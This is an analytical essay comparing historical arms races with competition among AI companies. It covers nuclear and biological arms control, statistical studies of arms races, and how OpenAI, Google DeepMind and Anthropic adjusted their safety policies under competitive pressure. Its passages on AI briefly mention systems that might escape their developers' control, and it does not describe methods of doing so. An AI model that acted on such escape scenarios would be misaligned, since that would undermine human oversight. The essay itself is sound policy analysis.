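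The United States and Russia could both add warheads to missiles they already have. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads faster if the United States began doing so. In October, Balzer argued that the Trump administration would be right to add them anyway (*A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

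#### Three arsenals instead of two

The American government objected to the old limits mainly because they did not cover China's weapons or Russia's short-range ones. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China had about 240 warheads in 2009 and about 620 in January 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, although its latest report also says that production slowed in 2024 (quoted in Schneider, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, 2026).

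American forecasts of China's nuclear stockpile have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low, as they were for the Soviet Union. An older post by the Federation of American Scientists called past projections highly inflated. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile, then in the low 200s of warheads, to double within ten years, but it had roughly tripled by 2024.

A third arsenal makes it harder to define a fair limit. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, and each of them wants as many as the United States. If Russia and China have 1,550 each, the United States wants 3,100. Both rivals then want 3,100, so the United States wants 6,200. The only number that satisfies all three is zero. The problem is much smaller if each country wants only enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, because that number depends less on how many its rivals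 have.

China has its own reason to refuse a freeze, which would leave it with about a sixth of the American stockpile. It denies taking part in any arms race and has long said that the United States and Russia must cut first. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises a different explanation by the analyst Tong Zhao, who thinks Chinese leaders came to believe that apparent weakness invited American pressure, and that they want to undermine America's confidence in its own dominance. An agreement that preserved American superiority would defeat that purpose, just as a naval freeze in 1900 would have defeated Tirpitz's. Russia's interests are mixed. Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that part of Russia likes the Chinese build-up because it helps against the United States.

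Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but they set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia cut first, which may slightly improve the prospects for limits. But Trump said that China had asked for an American cut of 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its build-up, and that he would find this hard. Such a cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China has now. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the new dialogue useful but far from enough. The same three countries, with Britain and France, have held nuclear talks since 2010 without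 tangible results. He suggests that all five freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking any other country to do the same. His advisers thought that germs were slow and unreliable on a battlefield, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that further research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Restraint was therefore the better choice for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did.

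The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted these terms largely because it did not expect cheating to matter much.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it built a network of institutes and factories called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some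 Western scientists found this plausible for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union's reasons for cheating are less clear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing too. If Soviet leaders also believed this, inspections in both countries might have reassured them. But military officials also wanted the weapons and the budgets that came with them, and a programme that grew so much after the treaty looks more like an attempt to gain an advantage than a precaution. The convention still had some success, since most members seem to have obeyed it and it made biological weapons disreputable. However,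 the members it worked for had little desire for these weapons, and it did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them most.

Later attempts to add inspections failed. After years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

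AI falls between nuclear and biological weapons in how much outsiders can see. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what the models inside can do, much as they could show a missile silo but not the number of warheads. Inspectors face a harder version of the Biopreparat problem, because the same equipment serves peaceful and dangerous purposes. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, so many proposals for verifying AI agreements start there.

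Missiles, like battleships, earned no revenue, so governments could cut them without hurting anyone except the contractors. Civilian nuclear power could continue under inspection. Biotechnology is closer to AI in commercial value, and fear of losing trade secrets helped defeat a proposal for inspections in 2001. AI companies have even more to protect, since inspectors would want to examine the same model that the companies sell.

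Two countries built about 97% of all the nuclear warheads ever made, so for forty years an agreement between them was almost equivalent to one among all nuclear states. AI is similar at the level of governments, because nearly all frontier AI companies are in the United States or China. But half a dozen companies make the technology, and some publish their models for anyone to copy. The difficulties over New START suggest how much one additional party can complicate an agreement, even when only states build the weapons.

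The comparison with AI is weakest on the danger that the technology poses to its own maker. A stored warhead does nothing until somebody uses it, and nuclear deterrence relies on the fear of retaliation. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, and went ahead. AI developers who fear losing control of a future system have no comparable calculation to settle the question.

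A similar fear did contribute to Nixon's decision, since he cited the potentially uncontrollable consequences of biological weapons. But his generals hardly wanted the weapons he gave up. The Soviet government valued its weapons more, and after the accident at Sverdlovsk it moved anthrax production to a larger plant in Kazakhstan. It could do this partly because it had hidden the cause of the deaths from its own citizens. An AI company would find it harder to conceal a similar accident if it had to answer to courts, customers and a free press.

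## Statistical studies and surveys of arms races

Famous arms races are a poor sample, because historians write most about the ones that ended in war or came close. Statistical studies instead look for patterns across many rivalries. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces much of this work to Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War.

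### Richardson's equations

Let *x* and *y* be the arms of countries A and B, measured for example by yearly military spending. Richardson's model has them changing at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

- *k* and *l* are reaction terms, for how strongly each country responds to the other's arms.
- *a* and *b* are "fatigue" terms, for how much the burden of its existing arms holds a country back.
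- *g* and *h* are "grievance" terms, for whatever leads a country to arm regardless of what its rival has. Goodwill makes them negative.

A race is stable if the reactions to a small increase in spending die away. Suppose A raises its spending by 1. B eventually responds by raising its own by *l*/*b*, and A then raises its spending by a further *kl*/(*ab*). Each full round of reactions therefore multiplies the previous increase by *kl*/(*ab*), so the increases die away if *kl* is smaller than *ab* and keep growing if it is larger.

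The table follows two identical countries that each start by spending 5 a year, with both grievance terms equal to 1.

| Reaction (*k*, *l*) | Fatigue (*a*, *b*) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 31 | 101 | 291 |

Spending levels off at 10 in the first row and never stops rising in the second. Grievances affect how high spending goes but not whether the race is stable.

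An unstable pair can also disarm. If goodwill changes both grievance terms in the second row to −1, the countries are balanced when each has an arms level of 10. If both start at 9, their arms fall to zero, and if both start at 11, their arms grow without limit. Richardson thought the European powers were near a balance in 1907 and 1908, and that slightly less arming might have prevented the First World War, though few historians would accept that.

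Adding countries makes an arms race harder to stabilize. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair is stable. With a reaction term of 0.15 and fatigue of 0.2, spending by two countries levels off. If a third country reacts in the same way, each country responds to two rivals, so its total reaction of 0.3 exceeds its fatigue and spending grows without limit.

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations include no payoffs for countries to weigh, so even a perfect fit to the data would not show whether the countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or deadlock.

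### Action and reaction in real budgets

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Their combined spending grew roughly exponentially, as the model predicts for an unstable race, and he took this as support for the model.

But many other processes produce the same curve. If arms makers and admirals in each country get 7% more every year whatever the neighbours do, spending grows exponentially on both sides and the two series move together almost perfectly. Two countries may also both be responding to a third. Smith calls this an identification problem, meaning that researchers cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. Dieter Senghaas, a German peace researcher, went further and argued that armament policy was driven mostly by domestic forces and that the rival was little more than a justification.

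Later researchers used longer time series and better statistical methods, but they had to make many choices that Richardson had left open. They could measure arms by dollars spent, share of national income or number of warheads, and they had to decide how many years a reaction takes. The results are sensitive to these choices, so a researcher can try combinations until one confirms what he already believed. A country's military budget last year also predicts this year's so well that its rival's budget can add little to the prediction.

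Smith reports that most surveys of this literature find only limited evidence of stable Richardson equations. In one of the better cases, spending by India and Pakistan fitted an action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both tested nuclear weapons. This record is disappointing for the model, but less so for the general idea that rivals respond to each other. Before the First World War, for example, Britain openly aimed for a navy as large as the next two combined, which was a rule for reacting to rivals. A government can also respond with a different weapon or after a long delay, and a regression on yearly budgets would miss such responses.

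### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers. He calculated how fast each side had been arming before each dispute, and found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Other researchers soon criticized both Wallace's sample and his measure. Erich Weede was among the first, in 1980, and Paul Diehl tried to repeat the study in 1983. Much of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars, which he had split into pairs of countries. A war between two alliances of three countries can become nine wars when counted this way, although the nine are hardly independent. He also included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War had been under way for years.

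Wallace measured an arms race by multiplying the two sides' growth rates. If one country's arms grow by 16% and the other's by 1%, the product is the same as when both grow by 4%, so a build-up by one side could be counted as a race. Diehl couldn't reproduce Wallace's scores because Wallace had not published them. He coded the disputes between 1816 and 1970 himself and found no clear relationship.

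In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample then tried several combinations of measures and lists of disputes. She found a positive link between arming and escalation with every combination, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. The table includes one of her tests, which uses Diehl's measure of an arms race.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
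|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's and Sample's results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Disputes that followed an arms race were about twice as likely as other disputes to become wars in Diehl's data, and about three times as likely in Sample's. But Diehl had only 12 wars to work with, and a gap like his would appear by chance about 30% of the time even if arms races made no difference. A gap like Sample's would appear by chance about 1 time in 3,000. These calculations treat every dispute as a separate event, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is when the same few powers quarrel repeatedly. Even so, Diehl's data are better read as inconclusive than as evidence that arms races are harmless.

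Wallace's figure of 82% is almost certainly far too high. In Sample's data, nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no preceding arms race. Richardson had noticed that historians mentioned an arms race in only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

#### The races that deterred

All three studies started from disputes, so they left out any arms race that prevented a dispute from arising. Such races would be important evidence for the view that preparing for war keeps the peace.

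Suppose 100 pairs of rivals don't race and have 40 disputes, of which 10% become wars, making 4 wars. Another 100 pairs do race and have only 10 disputes, of which 30% become wars, making 3. Someone who looked only at disputes would conclude that racing triples the risk of war, although the pairs that raced fought fewer wars.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races first, without looking at whether a dispute followed. They studied pairs of states that saw each other as strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, and found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. This is the best statistical evidence against the view that arms races generally deter conflict, although some may have. The evidence is mostly about conventional arms, and later work by Sample suggests that nuclear weapons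 may weaken the link between arms races and war.

#### Cause or symptom?

Governments that expect a war have a reason to arm. Eritrea and Ethiopia arguably began arming against each other in 1996 and went to war in 1998. The build-up may have made war more likely, or their border dispute may have caused both the build-up and the war.

Hostility alone could produce the pattern in the table. In a hypothetical sample, 40 of 50 pairs of bitter enemies race, as do 20 of 200 pairs of milder rivals. Bitter enemies have a 20% chance of war and milder rivals a 5% chance, whether they race or not. On average, 9 of the 60 racing pairs would fight (15%), compared with 11 of the 190 other pairs (6%). Racing pairs would therefore fight more than twice as often, even though racing had no effect on the chance of war.

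Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues partly did this by comparing rivals with other rivals and modelling disputes and wars as separate processes, and they still found an association. But the category "strategic rival" includes both states with an old grudge and states already planning to fight each other, and no data set measures hostility well enough to control for it fully. Researchers still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are only a symptom of whatever does cause them.

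Researchers also disagree about what an arms race is. Two countries may both be arming for reasons unrelated to each other, and Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, points out that whether a mutual build-up is a race depends on the countries' motives. Budget figures don't show motives, so a study can count build-ups accurately and still get the number of arms races wrong.

### How arms races ended without war

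Most arms races don't lead straight to war. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared three ways of slowing one. A state can change its own forces without asking for anything in return, bargain tacitly by showing its rival that it will reciprocate restraint, or negotiate. They drew their examples from races that had not resulted in war and cited a list of eight by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, whose dates are used below.

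| Race | Years | What ended or eased it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | 1840–1866 | France turned to the threat from Prussia |
| France and Germany | 1874–1894 | France found an ally in Russia |
| Britain against France and Russia | 1884–1904 | Britain and France settled their colonial disputes |
| Argentina and Chile | 1890–1902 | Naval treaty and British arbitration of the border |
| Britain and Germany | 1898–1912 | Germany shifted money to its army |
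| Britain and the United States | 1916–1930 | Washington and London naval treaties |
| Japan and the United States | 1916–1922 | Washington naval treaty |
| United States and Soviet Union | from 1946 | Arms control, then the end of the Cold War |

Huntington's list shows that whether an arms race counts as leading to war can depend on when the researcher says it ended. He classifies the race between Britain and Germany as one without war because he ends it in 1912. A researcher who ended it two years later would count it as a race that led to the First World War. Japan and the United States also went to war, nineteen years after their race ended by his dating.

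Negotiated limits ended three of the eight races, and all three concerned large warships, which are hard to hide. Argentina and Chile capped their fleets, gave up warships already under construction, and let Britain settle the border dispute that had made them want the ships. In Richardson's terms, the naval limits restrained their reactions and the border settlement reduced their grievances. Most of the other races ended more because the rivals acquired different enemies or friends than because they agreed to stop. Eight cases are too few for percentages, but they give little reason to expect a race to end while the quarrel behind it is still growing.

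The effects of unilateral steps are hard to judge. Downs and colleagues show that if a country builds defences that make each enemy missile 10% less effective, the enemy may respond by building either more missiles or fewer. The enemy needs about 10% more missiles for each target, and the added expense may lead it to give up some targets. If it gives up 5% of them, it ends up with roughly 5% more missiles. If it gives up 15%, it ends up with roughly 6% fewer. Missile defence therefore intensifies an arms race only if the enemy is determined to remain able to hit nearly all its original targets.

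Tacit bargaining depends on each side reading the other correctly. Downs and colleagues list four obstacles: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, ambiguous actions and weak control over one's own forces. On the last of these, Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's restraint. A government that wants to reciprocate may therefore be unable to.

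### The perceptual dilemma

All of this evidence concerns what states did. To find out what their leaders wanted, the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed the United States Senate and a group of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and examined both countries' public declarations. He concluded in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985) that the nuclear race was a "perceptual dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

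*The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines the term by three conditions. Both sides like mutual arms reductions best. Both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms. Each believes the other would most like to be the only one armed. The first two conditions describe an assurance game, and the third is a mistaken belief about the opponent.

That mistake is enough to produce a race. With the payoffs used earlier for an assurance game, a leader should hold back if at least 50% confident that the other side will. But a leader who thinks the rival is in a prisoner's dilemma expects it to race whatever happens, so racing is worth 2 and restraint only 1. The rival reasons the same way, so both race, and each takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right.

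An observer would see both sides arm while sincerely saying they would prefer mutual reductions, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The two games would look different only if each side were sure the other would hold back, and neither side is ever sure of that.

This can happen without widespread misperception. In the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), both sides almost certainly prefer that nobody arms, but there is a small chance that either would arm regardless. Suppose 5% of leaders always arm. Another 5% hold back only if they are at least 96% sure the other side won't arm, another 5% only if they are at least 91% sure, and so on. Nobody can be more than 95% sure, so the second group arms. That leaves everyone at most 90% sure, so the third group arms, and eventually they all do. Baliga and Sjöström also find that even non-binding talks can make a race very unlikely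 if leaders who always arm are rare enough.

Plous proposed a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives, in which a state makes a few visible cuts and waits to see whether its rival responds. A rival with assurance-game preferences has a reason to follow once it believes the cuts are real, while one that wants an advantage will not reciprocate. The time limit restricts the first state's loss in that case. A second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), reports an experiment in which such initiatives produced significantly more cooperation from people in a perceptual dilemma than from people in a prisoner's dilemma. Without the initiatives, both groups kept competing, so an initiative can help reveal which game is being played when observing the race cannot.

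The surveys are weaker evidence than the experiment. Senators have good reason to tell a researcher that they favour mutual disarmament, whether or not they do, and the people who stood in for the Soviet elite had no control over missiles. For his 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred, which measures how the rivalry looked to third parties. By then he also accepted that real preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. The deep cuts of 1991 are consistent with his account of the later Cold War, but they are equally consistent with a change in what Soviet leaders wanted.

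Oye, by contrast, advises anyone who observes a conflict to consider deadlock first, before asking why the parties missed a common interest. This is sensible advice when the only evidence is behaviour. Plous looked for other evidence, though it was imperfect.

### What a survey about AI would have to ask

The call for pacing in September 2026 leaves the same ambiguity. The executives who endorsed it showed at most that they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If they meant it, that rules out deadlock but not a prisoner's dilemma, in which players have the same preference.

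Using Plous's method, a researcher could ask each company's leaders to rank the four outcomes for their own company and guess how their rivals would rank them, then compare the guesses with the rivals' answers. American and Chinese officials could do the same for their countries. If both sides ranked mutual restraint first and guessed that the other ranked winning first, the race would be a perceptual dilemma. An opinion poll limited to whether AI is moving too fast cannot show this, because respondents don't say what they would want if the other country carried on, or what they think the other country wants. Anonymity would encourage candour, but there are so few frontier AI companies that their chief executives might doubt their answers would stay anonymous.

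The statistical studies are harder to apply to AI races than the surveys. If several companies increased their spending on data centres at once, this would fit Richardson's equations, but it could also have a common cause such as cheap capital or growing customer demand. The arms race data sets cover states, most of which survive for generations and can fight the same rival several times, whereas companies merge, run out of money and lose staff to competitors. The outcome in those data sets is war, which has no counterpart between companies. The closest equivalent for AI would be serious accidents caused by haste, but a researcher would need many separate AI races to link such accidents to racing in general, and so far there has been roughly one.

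## How AI companies behaved under competition before July 2026

A single race is not enough for statistical analysis, but the companies in it have left a record of release dates, safety policies and budgets. Much of that record would look the same in any fast-moving industry. A company that rushes out a product because a rival has just launched one may just be competing as usual. The case for a social dilemma is stronger if the company also gave up precautions it thought worthwhile and would have preferred that every company keep them.

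Companies sometimes say that they would slow down if their competitors did. A sincere statement of this kind suggests that the company is in an assurance game, or in a repeated dilemma where it fears retaliation.

### Google's answer to ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had its own language model, LaMDA, but had let only a limited group of outsiders try it. Within three weeks, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was moving teams from other work to AI products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. That account relies on internal memos and recordings obtained by The New York Times, and partly on unnamed sources. A later New York Times article, reprinted by Deccan Herald, reports that Pichai declared a "code red" and describes company slides with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023. On 6 February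 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Given the timing, Google was almost certainly reacting to OpenAI, but it is less clear that it gave up safety to do so. According to The New York Times, the slides also included a faster track for ethics reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. The slides are better evidence than an anonymous complaint because they are a company document. But Google may also have decided that it had been too cautious, after seeing millions of people happily use a chatbot that made mistakes. If so, it lowered its standards because of what it had learned, and this is not an example of a social dilemma.

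OpenAI spent about six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI said it waited partly because it was worried about a race that would lower safety standards. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this danger further, but OpenAI went ahead with the release.

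### The pause letter

Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers, so no developer would have had to stop alone. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading company paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk signed the letter and founded xAI in the same month.

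Musk's behaviour is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would like everyone to stop but builds anyway. The letter's failure is weak evidence of such a dilemma, however, because the other companies' refusal is harder to interpret. They may have liked the race, distrusted their rivals, or thought that a model somewhat better than GPT-4 would not be dangerous. That last view was reasonable in 2023, and the models that followed soon after GPT-4 caused no catastrophe.

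### Shorter safety tests

Reports of hurried testing bear more directly on whether companies gave up safety for speed, but many rely on unnamed sources. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests for its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. A few days later, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

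OpenAI answered, plausibly, that automation had made its tests more efficient. In the revised policy, it said it could now improve models with less new training, so it released them more often and needed tests it could repeat quickly. A small update also needs less testing than a new generation. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

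When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as joint head of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a document on the model's safety tests. Both cases suggest that the companies put products ahead of safety, but neither shows that a company would have been more careful if its rivals had been.

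### What the companies wrote about their rivals

The companies' policies are more explicit about rivals. The table compares OpenAI's Charter (2018) with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Policy | What a rival does | How the company responds | Restraint or racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Comes close to AGI first and takes safety seriously | Stops competing and helps the rival | Promises restraint |
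| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Permits limited racing |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy | Is far behind, or has strong safety measures | Delays its most capable models until they are safe enough | Promises restraint in these cases |
| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework | Offers a similar model with few safeguards | May count its own release as adding little risk | Permits racing |

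#### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The Charter makes OpenAI's restraint depend on a rival's lead, whereas conditional cooperation normally depends on a rival's restraint. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" succeeds within two years. If every company kept such a promise, those behind would join the leader instead of racing it to the end. In a game of chicken, the promise would settle who gives way. OpenAI later cited the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways of giving itself the right incentives.

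The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough for it to help. Tan suggested that several AI chiefs each believe their own company is the safest. Leaders who believe this will never judge a rival safe enough to help.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) left out the Charter's promise to step aside. He expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects before going further, but didn't say what would trigger them. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so it had not formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to count on it.

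#### Matching a careless rival

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released or developed a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. The next sentence of OpenAI's announcement gives the conditions, so the statement sounds looser on its own than it is.

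Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10. OpenAI is at 8, and a careless rival releases a dangerous model at 3. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could drop to 4 but not to 3. Other companies with the same clause could do the same, but none of them could be the first to lower its safeguards or go below the careless company. The clause therefore prevents a spiral to zero, but it lets companies drop almost to the level of the least careful developer.

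Whether lowering safeguards adds to the overall risk depends on the danger. Once a rival offers a less protected model, people who want help with a biological weapon can use that instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent much less. But each additional system that might escape control adds another chance of disaster. If two poorly safeguarded systems each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 19%. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers AI that improves itself as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks.

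Google DeepMind distinguishes more carefully between these dangers. It considers the safeguards on other public models when deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, but does not list them as a consideration for models that could automate AI research. Its policy on protecting models from theft is looser than OpenAI's. Google may consider it enough to match the security of comparable models, whereas OpenAI must protect its models better than the careless rival does.

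In February 2025, Google also warned that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The introduction to the 2026 version omits that warning, though it says some of the measures will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

#### Anthropic's change of starting point

Anthropic's policy changed the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces the changes through three versions. The first, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The third,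 in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but lowered its starting point for future ones. It used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless, but now it starts from a lower standard and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too. The starting point matters because two companies that copy each other will keep racing if both start by racing.

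The new promise also binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a comparable model. Suppose there are four such competitors, all careful, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it has only a 41% chance of getting strong evidence about all four. Without that evidence, Anthropic is now free to continue, whereas previously it would still have been bound by its higher standard.

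Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly uses its lead to improve safety. Anthropic's promise lapses once its lead is gone, which is when the model predicts the most danger. The promise also applies only to AI systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause.

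Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted by Futurism. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". The company gave up its commitment in anticipation of what others might do. Suspicion can lead a player to do this in an assurance game, but a company that merely wanted to escape a burdensome promise could give the same explanation.

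Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real, and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. They also fault the old policy for giving Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that it had reached a danger threshold, because reaching one could trigger a pause. Their main worry about the industry is that other companies will copy the retreat but not the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate for it.

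The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* later said the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. If that assurance would be enough to make both slow down, their situation is closer to an assurance game.

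### Spending on data centres

Building data centres costs far more than writing policies. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025, though not all of this is for AI. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of the American economy in 2027.

Spending on computing power may reflect customer demand rather than an arms race, though some of that demand comes from the race itself. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all told investors in 2025 that they could not build fast enough to meet demand. In October 2025, OpenAI alone agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. Altman acknowledges that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks odd, and explains it by a belief in universal prosperity. OpenAI was therefore buying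 for customers it expected to have, and its decision depended on its beliefs about future demand.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. It will earn $14 billion if demand for AI booms and $4 billion if it does not. These outcomes are equally likely, so on average the data centre loses $1 billion. But in a boom, a company with a data centre also takes $4 billion of business from a rival without one.

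| Average result for a company | 50% chance of a boom | 70% chance of a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Builds alone | gains $1 billion | gains $3.8 billion |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | loses $1 billion | gains $1 billion |
| Only the rival builds | loses $2 billion | loses $2.8 billion |

If the chance of a boom is 50%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both build even though both would prefer a joint halt. If it is 70%, they are in a deadlock, because both prefer building to a joint halt. They build in either case, so their budgets don't reveal which game they are in. Pichai told investors in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much, which is also consistent with both games.

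AI companies' budgets are better evidence of what they would lose financially by slowing down than of how they handle safety, since the same chips can train a new model, test it or serve customers. A company that has paid for a data centre needs revenue from it, and investors may punish it for slowing down. AI shares fell in September 2026, after the heads of the leading companies called for pacing AI development.

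### Restraint without an agreement

Companies have sometimes held back on their own. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In summer 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests.

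These decisions are hard to reconcile with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always best. The companies may have cared about more than profit, or feared for their reputations. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so its restraint lasted only until competitors had largely caught up. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". If developers conclude from each uneventful release that they were too cautious, they may become less careful even without a rival.

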